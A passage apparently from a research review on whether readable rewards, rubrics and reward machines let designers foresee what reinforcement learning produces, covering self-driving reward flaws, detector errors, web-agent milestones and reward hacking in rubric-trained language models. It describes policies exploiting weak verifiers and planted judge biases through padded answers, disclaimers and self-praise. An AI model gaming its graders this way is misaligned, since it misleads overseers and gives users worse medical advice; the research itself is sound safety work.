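Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants treated the reward as a ranking of how good each situation was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. The participants were writing rewards rather than reading them, but someone who reads a reward as a ranking will also miss problems that arise as rewards add up. Clearer names wouldn't help, because the participants already knew what "hungry" and "thirsty" meant.

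The participants typically revised their rewards by trial and error, trying about four each. As a result, of the 22 who tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate test, under the same reward, agents trained with one algorithm spent about 232,000 steps not hungry and agents trained with another spent 107, a difference nobody could have predicted from the reward's four numbers alone.

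Published rewards have similar flaws. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined research on training self-driving cars. For nine papers, they could work out the total reward a car would get for driving halfway to its destination and crashing, and the total for staying parked. In seven of the nine, the total was higher for crashing.

They then asked how often a car could crash before its reward favoured leaving it parked. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 100 for a crash, while a parked car gets 0. On a 10-kilometre route, a successful trip earns 10 points and a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95. The car breaks even at 9.5 successful trips per crash, or one crash every 100 kilometres, counting the 5 kilometres driven before the crash. This reward would therefore favour driving a car that crashed every 101 kilometres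 over leaving it parked, even though a penalty of 100 looks severe next to 1 point per kilometre.

None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the most cautious reward, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for such a driver. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply, but the pattern is still striking. The terms in these rewards, such as progress and collisions, are easy to understand, and the papers were published in respected conferences and journals.

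A reader who has the necessary information can easily find this kind of flaw by comparing two imagined runs. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. They had to write to the other nine teams for the missing details. All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

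### Why ratings are not enough

Some researchers have asked users whether written rules are easier to understand than a neural network. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that revises safety rules for language-model agents using examples people have labelled safe or unsafe. A typical rule blocks any action that deletes files, unless the files are temporary. These rules don't provide reward, but they combine named conditions in much the same way as a reward built from named subgoals.

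Ma and colleagues showed ten practitioners four scenarios, each with a record of what the agent did, the correct label, and an explanation from the rules and from a language model that classified the same record. The practitioners rated both methods from 1 to 5:

| Question | Rules | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How easy is it to understand the decision? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy is it to improve the method? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
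| Would you trust it in production? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The gap was largest for improving the method. Participants could suggest exact changes to a rule, such as adding an exception, but doubted that changing the classifier's prompt would have only the intended effect. This is an advantage of written rules, and researchers have similarly corrected reward machines and checklists with a sentence or one added criterion.

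But these ratings measure how understandable the rules seemed. The participants already knew the correct label, so they never had to work out whether a rule had made the right decision, and they didn't predict what the rules would do with a new case. Siu and colleagues' participants preferred English text but judged it no more accurately, and Rani and colleagues' participants preferred goals although they wrote better rewards. People could therefore rate rules as highly interpretable and still predict their effects poorly. In a stronger test, people would see a new record without its label and judge whether the rule would block the action and whether it should.

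Ma and colleagues started from expert-written rules that missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs on tasks for simulated robots and flagged 31 safe runs as unsafe on tasks that involved running code. People could read every rule, but reading them had not been enough to find these errors.

### Training, examples and scores

One reply to these results is that people only need more practice and better tools. Siu and colleagues' participants were new to the task, and the experts among them may have had little experience checking specifications by hand. Courses in formal methods mostly teach people to write and prove things about specifications, while auditors and lawyers learn to look for ways around a rule. Siu and colleagues suggested training people to look for these loopholes. They also suggested showing example runs next to a specification, or asking people to pick the valid specification from several,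 so that they can't just approve whatever they see.

Siu later tested part of this with different co-authors. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), 55 people judged specifications for a similar grid game as "valid" or "invalid". One group only gave answers. A second group had to draw three winning runs before answering "valid", or one losing run before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but a program checked whether each run satisfied the specification. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and did not differ significantly between the groups.

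The experiment doesn't rule out that better training would help. It was a single session with ten specifications per person, the groups were small, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if someone in the third group gave up on drawing a run and guessed. The exercise may also have encouraged the habit it was meant to correct, because anyone inclined to answer "valid" had to find three winning runs but didn't have to look for a losing one. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, so months of practice might achieve more than a short tutorial, though most people who use a system would still be unable to check its specification.

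Another approach avoids making people read formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that starts with a large set of candidate formulas and shows the user example runs. The user labels each run as acceptable or not and, when able, answers questions in plain language. The program then discards the formulas that conflict with each label. For example, the label for a panel on which red stays on forever would reveal whether the user meant "until" to require that green eventually come on. This could produce a more accurate specification than asking the user to write one. But the user would approve examples rather than the formula, and would be no better able to read it later or notice an error in a case the program never showed.

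Examples can also help people who set the weights of a reward. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a score that measures how well a reward agrees with an expert's preferences. The expert compares pairs of runs and chooses the better one in each pair. A program then checks which run the reward ranks higher. If the reward agrees with the expert on P pairs and disagrees on Q, and there are no ties, the score is

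(P − Q) / (P + Q).

A reward that agrees on 12 pairs and disagrees on 3 scores 9/15, or 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1, and complete disagreement gives −1.

Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander, six with this score and five without it. Both groups could watch the clips and see the total reward for each run, so the score only summarised information they already had. It still seemed to help. Agents trained on rewards from the group with the score landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other group. People with the score also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. The size of the improvement is very uncertain with so few participants. Even those with the score adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

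Designers can use the score to detect that something is wrong with a reward without understanding the reward itself. They can keep changing the weights until the score goes up, much as they would by trial and error. A high score also applies only to the kinds of runs that the expert compared. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the score, warns that it can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

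## Whether a subgoal's name matches what is measured

A designer can understand the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" and still not know when a car following it will stop. A camera image is a grid of coloured dots, so a neural network has to determine whether it contains a red light. The second premise, that each name is true in just the cases designers have in mind, depends on that network. If the network's outputs also set the reward, so does the third premise, that designers read what training optimises.

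In a simulated grid, a line of code can check whether the agent has the key. Such a simple check is rarely possible with camera images, web pages or written answers, where a neural network may have to assign the subgoal names instead. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that people can still trace how explicit rules turned those names into a decision. The trace is faithful to the rules, but it doesn't explain how the network arrived at the names.

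### How detector errors add up

Suppose a reward has ten subgoals and the detector for each is right 95 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten verdicts are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

So 40 per cent of runs contain at least one wrong verdict, although each detector looks good by itself. With 20 subgoals, the figure rises to 64 per cent.

A reward machine checks for events at every step, so each step is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector fires wrongly on 1 per cent of steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A single false alarm may leave the machine in the wrong stage for the rest of the run.

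High accuracy can also be misleading when an event is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes a grid with 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The coffee detector is right 99 per cent of the time, both at the coffee machines and elsewhere. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, the agent is at a coffee machine 200 times, and the detector fires on 198 of those visits. It also fires on 106 of the other 10,600 visits, so only 198 of its 304 detections, or 65 per cent, are correct.

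In practice, detectors' mistakes are often not independent. If the detectors all fail in the same few runs, more than 60 per cent of runs will be free of errors. But if a detector makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same thing, checking again doesn't help.

### Agents that act on uncertain labels

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied agents that can't be sure which stage of a reward machine they have reached. The simulator knows which events really happened, and these correct labels set the reward during training. The agent has only a detector's guesses, and it needs them to decide what to do next. Li and colleagues compared three ways of working out the stage:

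- **Committing:** the program treats the detector's most likely answer as true.
- **Independent updating:** the program keeps a probability for every stage and treats each guess as separate evidence.
- **Whole-history prediction:** a network learns to predict the stage from everything the agent has observed so far.

In the simplest task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Some squares contain pyrite, which looks like gold but is worthless. The detector gives one nearby pyrite square a 60 per cent chance of containing gold. With the committing method, the robot typically dug there and went straight to the depot with nothing of value.

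Independent updating produced a different mistake. Suppose the detector gives a square a 30 per cent chance of containing gold. The program calculates a 51 per cent chance (1 − 0.7²) that the robot has gold after two digs there, and a 97 per cent chance after ten. But digging again doesn't change whether the square contained gold, so the real chance stays at 30 per cent. The trained robot dug in the same places repeatedly.

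The same error spoiled a cleaning task. A robot had to make sure that three kitchen chores were done, but it couldn't see the kitchen from the hallway. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already. Independent updating raised the estimated chance that a given chore was done to 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98 per cent, after ten steps in the hallway, so the robot wandered around outside the kitchen and never cleaned anything.

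In a driving task, the committing method led the agent to reverse through a junction, where it couldn't see the traffic light. The light was usually not red, so the program counted the agent as obeying it, even when the agent had run a red light.

In every task, agents with whole-history prediction did about as well as agents with the correct labels. Agents that had a memory but no reward machine made little progress. However, in the three larger tasks, the whole-history network learned from 2,000 runs labelled with the true stage. A new reward machine would also need a new network.

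The reward in these experiments followed the diagram except for small penalties of 0.02 for each move in the gold task and 0.05 for opening the kitchen door or doing a chore. A designer could have been right about what earned reward and still been surprised by the robot that dug in one place. The errors would do more damage if the detector also set the reward. For example, if the robot earned reward for raising the estimated chance that it had gold, ten digs in the same bad square would earn 97 per cent of the maximum.

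### Learning a machine from unreliable detectors

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the detectors' probabilities help set the reward. The program also learns the reward machine from the detectors' output, using a method that Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*. For each run, it samples ten versions of what might have happened, then searches for a short machine that explains most of the likely versions. If the machine's predictions often conflict with how runs end, the program searches for a better one.

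The researchers tested detectors that were right 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the time. In the main experiments, only the detectors for the first events in a task were unreliable. Agents had to deliver coffee, deliver coffee and mail, or visit four locations in order. With detectors at 100 or 90 per cent, agents with a learned machine eventually did about as well as agents with an expert's machine. At 80 per cent, they did worse on the four-location task. An older method that treated every label as correct solved these tasks with perfect detectors but did much worse with unreliable ones.

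With detectors that were 80 per cent accurate, agents reliably learned to visit up to three locations, but performance started to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. If detector errors are independent, three reports are all right 51 per cent of the time and five only 33 per cent, so the program has fewer error-free examples of longer tasks to learn from.

In one test of the coffee task, all three detectors were unreliable, and the learned machine did better than the expert's. With the expert's machine, false alarms could take the agent from the start to the end of the task, and this became more likely with every step. The learned machine slowed this increase, so fewer runs ended early. But its structure partly reflected the detectors' mistakes, so it could mislead a designer who read it as a plain description of the task.

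The researchers also replaced the simulated detectors with simple trained classifiers. The classifiers' average F1 scores were 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. F1 accounts for both missed events and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Even agents with the expert's machine did not fully learn the task. This test is probably closer to real use, because a trained classifier tends to repeat its mistakes.

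All of these experiments assume that the program is always told correctly when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, for example by a human supervisor. Without that information, the program would be much worse at distinguishing a wrong machine from a wrong label.

### Names that fit the rules but mean something else

A detector can also be consistent but track the wrong thing, especially when engineers train it only on whether the final result was right. Neural reward machines use this kind of training. The designer supplies the stages and rules, and a network learns from the rewards which observations correspond to which names. Li and colleagues describe related work on images by Umili and colleagues as similar to independent updating. Learning the names from rewards avoids labelling events, but the rewards may not contain enough information to determine what each name means.

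Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call such failures "reasoning shortcuts". The network satisfies the rules and gets the right answers, but the names have unintended meanings. In one of their examples, a car must stop for pedestrians and red lights, and training checks only whether it stops. The "red light" detector can fire for pedestrians too without causing any training error.

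A scene can contain a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither. If it contains neither, both detectors must stay off. In each of the other three cases, at least one detector must fire, which can happen in three ways. So 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, combinations of meanings fit the training data perfectly, and only one is intended.

The mistake can remain harmless until someone reuses the names in a new rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine adding an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. If the network labels pedestrians only as "red light", the car may drive into them, even though the new rule would look correct to anyone who read it.

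Some rules allow even simpler shortcuts. Marra and colleagues describe a network that sees three images of digits and learns only that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can always satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

The same problem arises when a reward treats its subgoals alike. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 after visiting a forge, a mill, a well and a barn in any order, and a network learns which place each name refers to from this reward alone. It can match the names to the places in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and all of them fit the reward equally well, although the designers intended only one.

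If the network learns one of the other 23, the diagram still looks right and the agent still completes the task, so testing its success rate would not reveal the error. But a designer would be misled if they read in a log that the agent had reached the mill, or if they added a rule that it must stay away from the barn.

The number of possible mix-ups depends on the task. The table assumes that the training runs cover enough different orders:

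| Task | Ways to match names to places |
|---|---|
| all four in any order | 24 |
| forge first, then the others in any order | 6 |
| forge and mill in any order, then well and barn in any order | 4 |
| forge, mill, well, barn, in that order | 1 |

A reader can find this risk by checking the specification for two names that could be swapped without changing the reward in any run. Training with that reward can't teach a network to tell the two apart.

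### Ways to pin the names down

The most direct remedy is to label some examples by hand. In the task with four places in any order, labelling the forge reduces the 24 possibilities to 6. Labelling the mill as well leaves 2, and a third label leaves only the intended one. Labelling takes human work, which learning from the reward was supposed to avoid. Marconato and colleagues regard finding effective remedies that need little labelling as an open problem.

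Training on several tasks that share subgoal names can also help. Suppose the car also trains on emergencies, in which it must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights. The "pedestrian" detector now has to fire for every pedestrian and never for a red light alone. This reduces the 27 combinations to 4. The "pedestrian" detector has the right meaning in all four, but the "red light" detector can still fire for pedestrians, because neither task penalises that mistake.

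Engineers can also use a large pretrained model that associates words with images. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, without special training, was nearly as good a detector in the driving task as a network trained on correct labels. Marra and colleagues warn that this approach can carry over the pretrained model's own mismatches. A model may have learned the ordinary meaning of "clean" but not how clean a particular designer wants a kitchen to be.

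Users can correct names when they see a mistake, and extra rules can exclude some wrong meanings, but neither guarantees that only the intended meaning remains. The agent's success doesn't show that a name matches what its detector measures either, so a designer who wants to know has to test the detector on labelled cases.

### Milestones that train a second network

MiRA, a training method from Google DeepMind, starts with readable subgoals but uses them to train another network. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) applied it to agents that carry out tasks on simulated websites, such as a forum, a shop and a code-hosting site. Agents trained without subgoals often got stuck halfway and repeated the same actions.

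The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro breaks each task into a fixed number of milestones, usually four. For a request to ask a sports forum about running shoes under $100, it wrote milestones along these lines:

1. Go to the sports forum.
2. Start a new post.
3. Write a title and text asking for shoes under $100.
4. Submit the post.

Anyone can read this list, but the agent doesn't earn a fixed reward for each item. The reward comes from a longer process:

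1. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges, after each step of a run, which milestones the agent has completed.
2. A program converts these verdicts into progress labels between 0 and 1, using only successful runs.
3. A network called the potential critic learns to predict the labels from the task, the agent's past actions and the current page.
4. The agent's extra reward for an action is the resulting change in the critic's output, multiplied by a weight of 0.3.

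The program fills in the labels between milestones by drawing a straight line. Suppose the agent completes the second of four milestones at step 4 and the third at step 8. The labels are:

| Step | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

If an action raises the critic's output from 0.50 to 0.60, the agent receives a reward of 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, whether or not it completed a milestone. It receives another 1 if a separate learned model classifies the whole task as successful.

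An agent based on the open model Gemma 3 12B completed 43.0 per cent of 165 test tasks when trained with MiRA, and 35.1 per cent after the same number of training rounds with WebRL, an earlier method without milestones. Removing the potential critic from MiRA also lowered the result to about 35 per cent, so the critic probably accounts for most of the gain. On a set of 812 tasks from the same simulated sites, the MiRA agent completed 30.4 per cent and the WebRL agent 24.0 per cent. With the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B, the gap on the 165 tasks was narrower, with 41.2 per cent for MiRA and 38.8 per cent for WebRL.

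### How well the milestones track success

Wang and colleagues checked whether runs that completed the milestones also completed the task. Among runs that completed every milestone, 79 per cent succeeded (a precision of 0.79), but only 60 per cent of all successful runs had completed every milestone (a recall of 0.60). Scoring each run by the fraction of milestones it completed gave an AUROC of 0.84, meaning that a randomly chosen successful run would score higher than a randomly chosen failed one about 84 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

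These figures don't show how often Gemini judged an individual milestone correctly. A successful run can miss a milestone because the judge made a mistake or because the agent found another way to do the task. For example, one shop task was to look up recent Xbox controllers, and the first milestone was to search for them on Wikipedia. An agent that found them through the shop's own search could succeed and still miss that milestone. Wang and colleagues checked their separate failure classifier against human labels on 40 examples, but they report no such check of the milestone judge.

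The figures also depend on the agent. With the same milestones and the same judge, the AUROC was 0.79 for runs by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 for runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a reader can't tell from the text of the milestones how well they will track success for a particular agent.

The final judgement has a similar problem. After training with MiRA, agents got stuck less often, but a larger share of failures came from stopping with a wrong result. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the model that judges success, which often checks whether the agent reached the right page without checking its answer. In such cases, the label "task completed" is closer to a measure of whether the agent reached the right page.

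### What the list of milestones no longer shows

The milestones don't show a reader how much reward an action will earn. The critic may give credit between milestones, and its output may rise when the agent has made no real progress. Its training labels came only from successful runs, so it had no labelled examples of failure. The straight-line labels also count every milestone as an equal share of the task, even if one takes a click and another requires a difficult search.

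The weight on the critic also affects how many tasks agents complete. In a shorter experiment, they completed 30.9 per cent with a weight of 0, 36.4 per cent with 0.3, 28.5 per cent with 0.5 and 25.5 per cent with 0.8, so too much reward for progress was worse than none. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting to progress on subgoals at the expense of the task.

The method resembles potential-based shaping but leaves out the discount factor, so it lacks the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The reward's designers at first described its effect too confidently. The earlier March version of *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) said that using milestones only as extra rewards guaranteed that they would not bias the agent against the real goal. The November version explicitly says that there is no such guarantee.

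MiRA's reward is better described as a learned model that scores each step than as a set of "rigid semantic checkpoints", which is what Wang and colleagues call their milestones. They contrast the milestones with such models, but acknowledge that MiRA can be seen as a way to train one. The milestones are readable instructions for producing training labels, much like the written instructions given to human raters. The third premise fails here because training optimises the critic's output, which a designer can't work out from the list of milestones.

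A simpler version could give the agent a fixed reward whenever Gemini judged a new milestone complete. Gemini could still make mistakes, but a designer could trace every extra reward to a named milestone. Wang and colleagues didn't test a variant like this, so their results don't show whether the less readable critic was necessary for the gain.

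## Whether a readable reward predicts what training produces

Training may produce a policy that nobody wanted even if the designer understands every line of the rubric. The fourth premise is that designers can foresee what training produces by reading the reward. Several groups have tested this by training language models on rubrics for hundreds of steps and scoring the answers with judges that were not used in training.

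Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and separately on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the usual weighted sum. The four main runs differed only in the prompts and the verifier.

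### Checking the verifier against stronger judges

Two runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and two used a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same criteria, but the reward did not use its verdicts. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92 per cent in both domains.

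Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and calculated what share of these credits the panel rejected. They call this the exploitation rate:

rate(t) = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion at checkpoint t but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion at checkpoint t, and 0 otherwise.

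Suppose that between two checkpoints the verifier for the earlier drug rubric starts to credit "explains when to take it" (weight 3) and "mentions the main side effects" (weight 2), and all three panel members reject the second credit. The exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40 per cent.

With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The larger policies scored better with the panel, but their rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

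The exploitation rate is the share of new credits that are false, so it can rise because false credits increase or because genuine ones decrease. If false credits stay at 39 while new credits fall from 100 to 60, the rate rises from 39 to 65 per cent. In these runs, false credits increased and real progress also stopped. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The weak verifier's score kept rising, so a designer who watched only the training reward would have seen no reason to stop.

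The results on HealthBench were similar. The policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues write that it lost 25 per cent of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19 per cent.) The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9 per cent and stayed near that level.

The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of medical experts on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs. The panel's unanimous rejections got an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100, averaged over passes and fails, compared with 80.2 for the strong verifier and 76.3 for the weak one. The strong verifier therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the 15 to 21 per cent of credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The rise under the weak verifier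 is harder to attribute to the panel's mistakes, especially since HealthBench scores fell too. But each configuration had only one training run, so it's unclear how much the figures would vary between runs.

### How verifiers credited unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups:

- **Partly met criteria (36 per cent):** the criterion required several things and the answer provided only some of them.
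- **Unstated content (35 per cent):** the verifier inferred a claim or a reason that the answer never gave.
- **Imprecise matches (29 per cent):** the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but didn't make the required claim.

Suppose a criterion is "recommends a low first dose and explains why", and the verifier wrongly credits an answer that recommends the dose without giving a reason. The error belongs in the first group if the verifier overlooked the missing reason, and in the second if it filled the reason in. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

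This is useful to designers. They can split a criterion with two parts into two criteria, or ask for an explicit statement.

The verifier's instructions can also change what a criterion means. Mahmoud and colleagues told every judge that an answer doesn't have to contain all the examples after words like "such as" or "including". A designer who writes "lists the main side effects, including nausea and rash" may expect both, but an answer that lists only nausea could still get full credit. The designer would have to read the verifier's instructions as well as the rubric to know this.

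### A warning sign in the policy's probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to detect when real progress stops. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculated how probable each answer was for the same policy with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average of

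log P(answer, without rubric) − log P(answer, with rubric),

divided by the length of the answer. It is usually negative, and a value close to zero means that the policy already tends to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The gap can therefore help designers decide when to stop training. But they get this information from the policy's behaviour and could not have learned it by reading the rubric.

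The same test showed that the untrained policy could already meet most of the rubrics' criteria. With the medical rubric in its instructions, it scored 0.75 with the panel. Without the rubric, its score was 0.25 and never rose above 0.38 during 450 steps of training with the weak verifier.

### When the rubric itself rewards worse answers

Even with a better verifier, a policy can meet the criteria and still write a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three frontier models judged each pair of answers both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

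The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long, and more complete, but worse in every other respect.

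However, these judges still had written criteria. They were given the first five qualities in the table and told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That probably made them harsher on the trained policy than judges without such instructions. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench's prompts, where the judges preferred the trained policy when they had the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't on 33 per cent of prompts, compared with 70 per cent in the main test (excluding ties).

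Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric criteria. In that classification, criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style, made up 90.2 per cent of the total weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria that it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest rise was for criteria that reward safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent.

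The evidence for this explanation is correlational. On prompts where the policy met more presence criteria, its answers tended to be longer and contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false didn't rise with the presence criteria, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and an answer with 60 has six. Testing the explanation properly would require changing the balance of the criteria and training again, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for future work.

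### Whether the criteria or the sum is to blame

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a study from September 2026, found an even larger reversal in medicine and tested a different explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. They measured coverage, which is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case. They also measured appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on. These criteria cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, for example whether it states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

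Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a retrained version, most of the fall came within the first 50 steps. When someone wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

The researchers then changed the reward in several ways without rewriting the criteria. The table also includes their own method, which does rewrite them. Each trained policy's figures are averages of three runs:

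| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| same criteria in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that summing them caused part of it by letting easy criteria make up for critical ones.

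The other two thirds remain unexplained. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for some of this, since grouping the criteria doesn't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. The two explanations are compatible, and a designer could both add penalties and change the sum.

This result counts somewhat against the case for legibility. The weighted sum is the easiest of these rewards to read and calculate by hand, but training on it produced the worst answers. A judge's single overall rating is the hardest to predict, and it did about as well as the researchers' own method. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results from an overall rating.

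As in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, language models judged the trained policies' answers, and no doctor graded them. But the fall appeared in every run and with judges from different companies. When two models compared the answers without a rubric, one chose the untrained model's answer in 66 per cent of pairs and the other in 94 per cent.

### What a designer could have foreseen

Designers could have predicted some of this before training by reading Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics. Almost all the criteria reward adding something, so longer answers will tend to score higher.

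*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a more exact check. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward, in points:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|
| name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
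| paraphrase the answer | about +1 | about +1 |

The weighted sum gives an answer a higher score if it drops its most important advice and names one more item. That is a serious warning, and finding it requires no training. However, the researchers chose edits that resembled what trained policies do, so they already knew what to look for. The check also only involves running the reward on examples, so designers could use it just as well on a learned reward model that nobody can read.

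The same kind of check was less successful in other domains. The researchers measured how much reward an answer gained from correct, relevant material that no criterion had asked for, and compared this with what happened to appropriateness after training with the weighted sum:

| Domain | Reward for extra material | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Writing | +18.9 | +16.0 |
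| Dialogue | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Science | +10.8 | −11.2 |

Extra material earned almost as much reward in writing as in medicine, but the writing policy improved. The researchers suggest that this policy may integrate the material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question open. Someone who had seen only the rewards would probably have expected the writing policy to do badly too.

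Throughout this training, the rubrics stayed as readable as before. For any answer, a designer could still look up which criteria had earned the reward and check whether the answer met them. But, in line with Goodhart's law, the rubrics became less useful for predicting what a high-scoring answer would be like, because a heavily optimised policy may meet the criteria by listing everything a verifier might credit.

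### Planting a hidden preference in the judge

In real training, a judge has many biases, and it's hard to tell which of them the policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

R = R_clean + 0.5b,

where R_clean is a judge's score for the answer against the rubric, and b is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. They tried four features on two tasks, following instructions and giving medical advice, and trained Qwen3-4B separately for each combination. The table shows the step at which hacking began:

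| Hidden preference | Instructions | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| particular words | 116 | 91 |
| phrases that bless the user | none | 68 |
| a particular format | 301 | none |
| praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |

The policy exploited the preference in six of the eight runs. Typically, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The damage also appeared in a separate evaluation on HealthBench, where the untrained model scored 42.8, a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and one trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 36.1.

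The rubrics for each task were the same in every run. A designer who had read them would have made the same prediction for all four features, and could not have known whether hacking would start at step 68, at step 460 or not at all.

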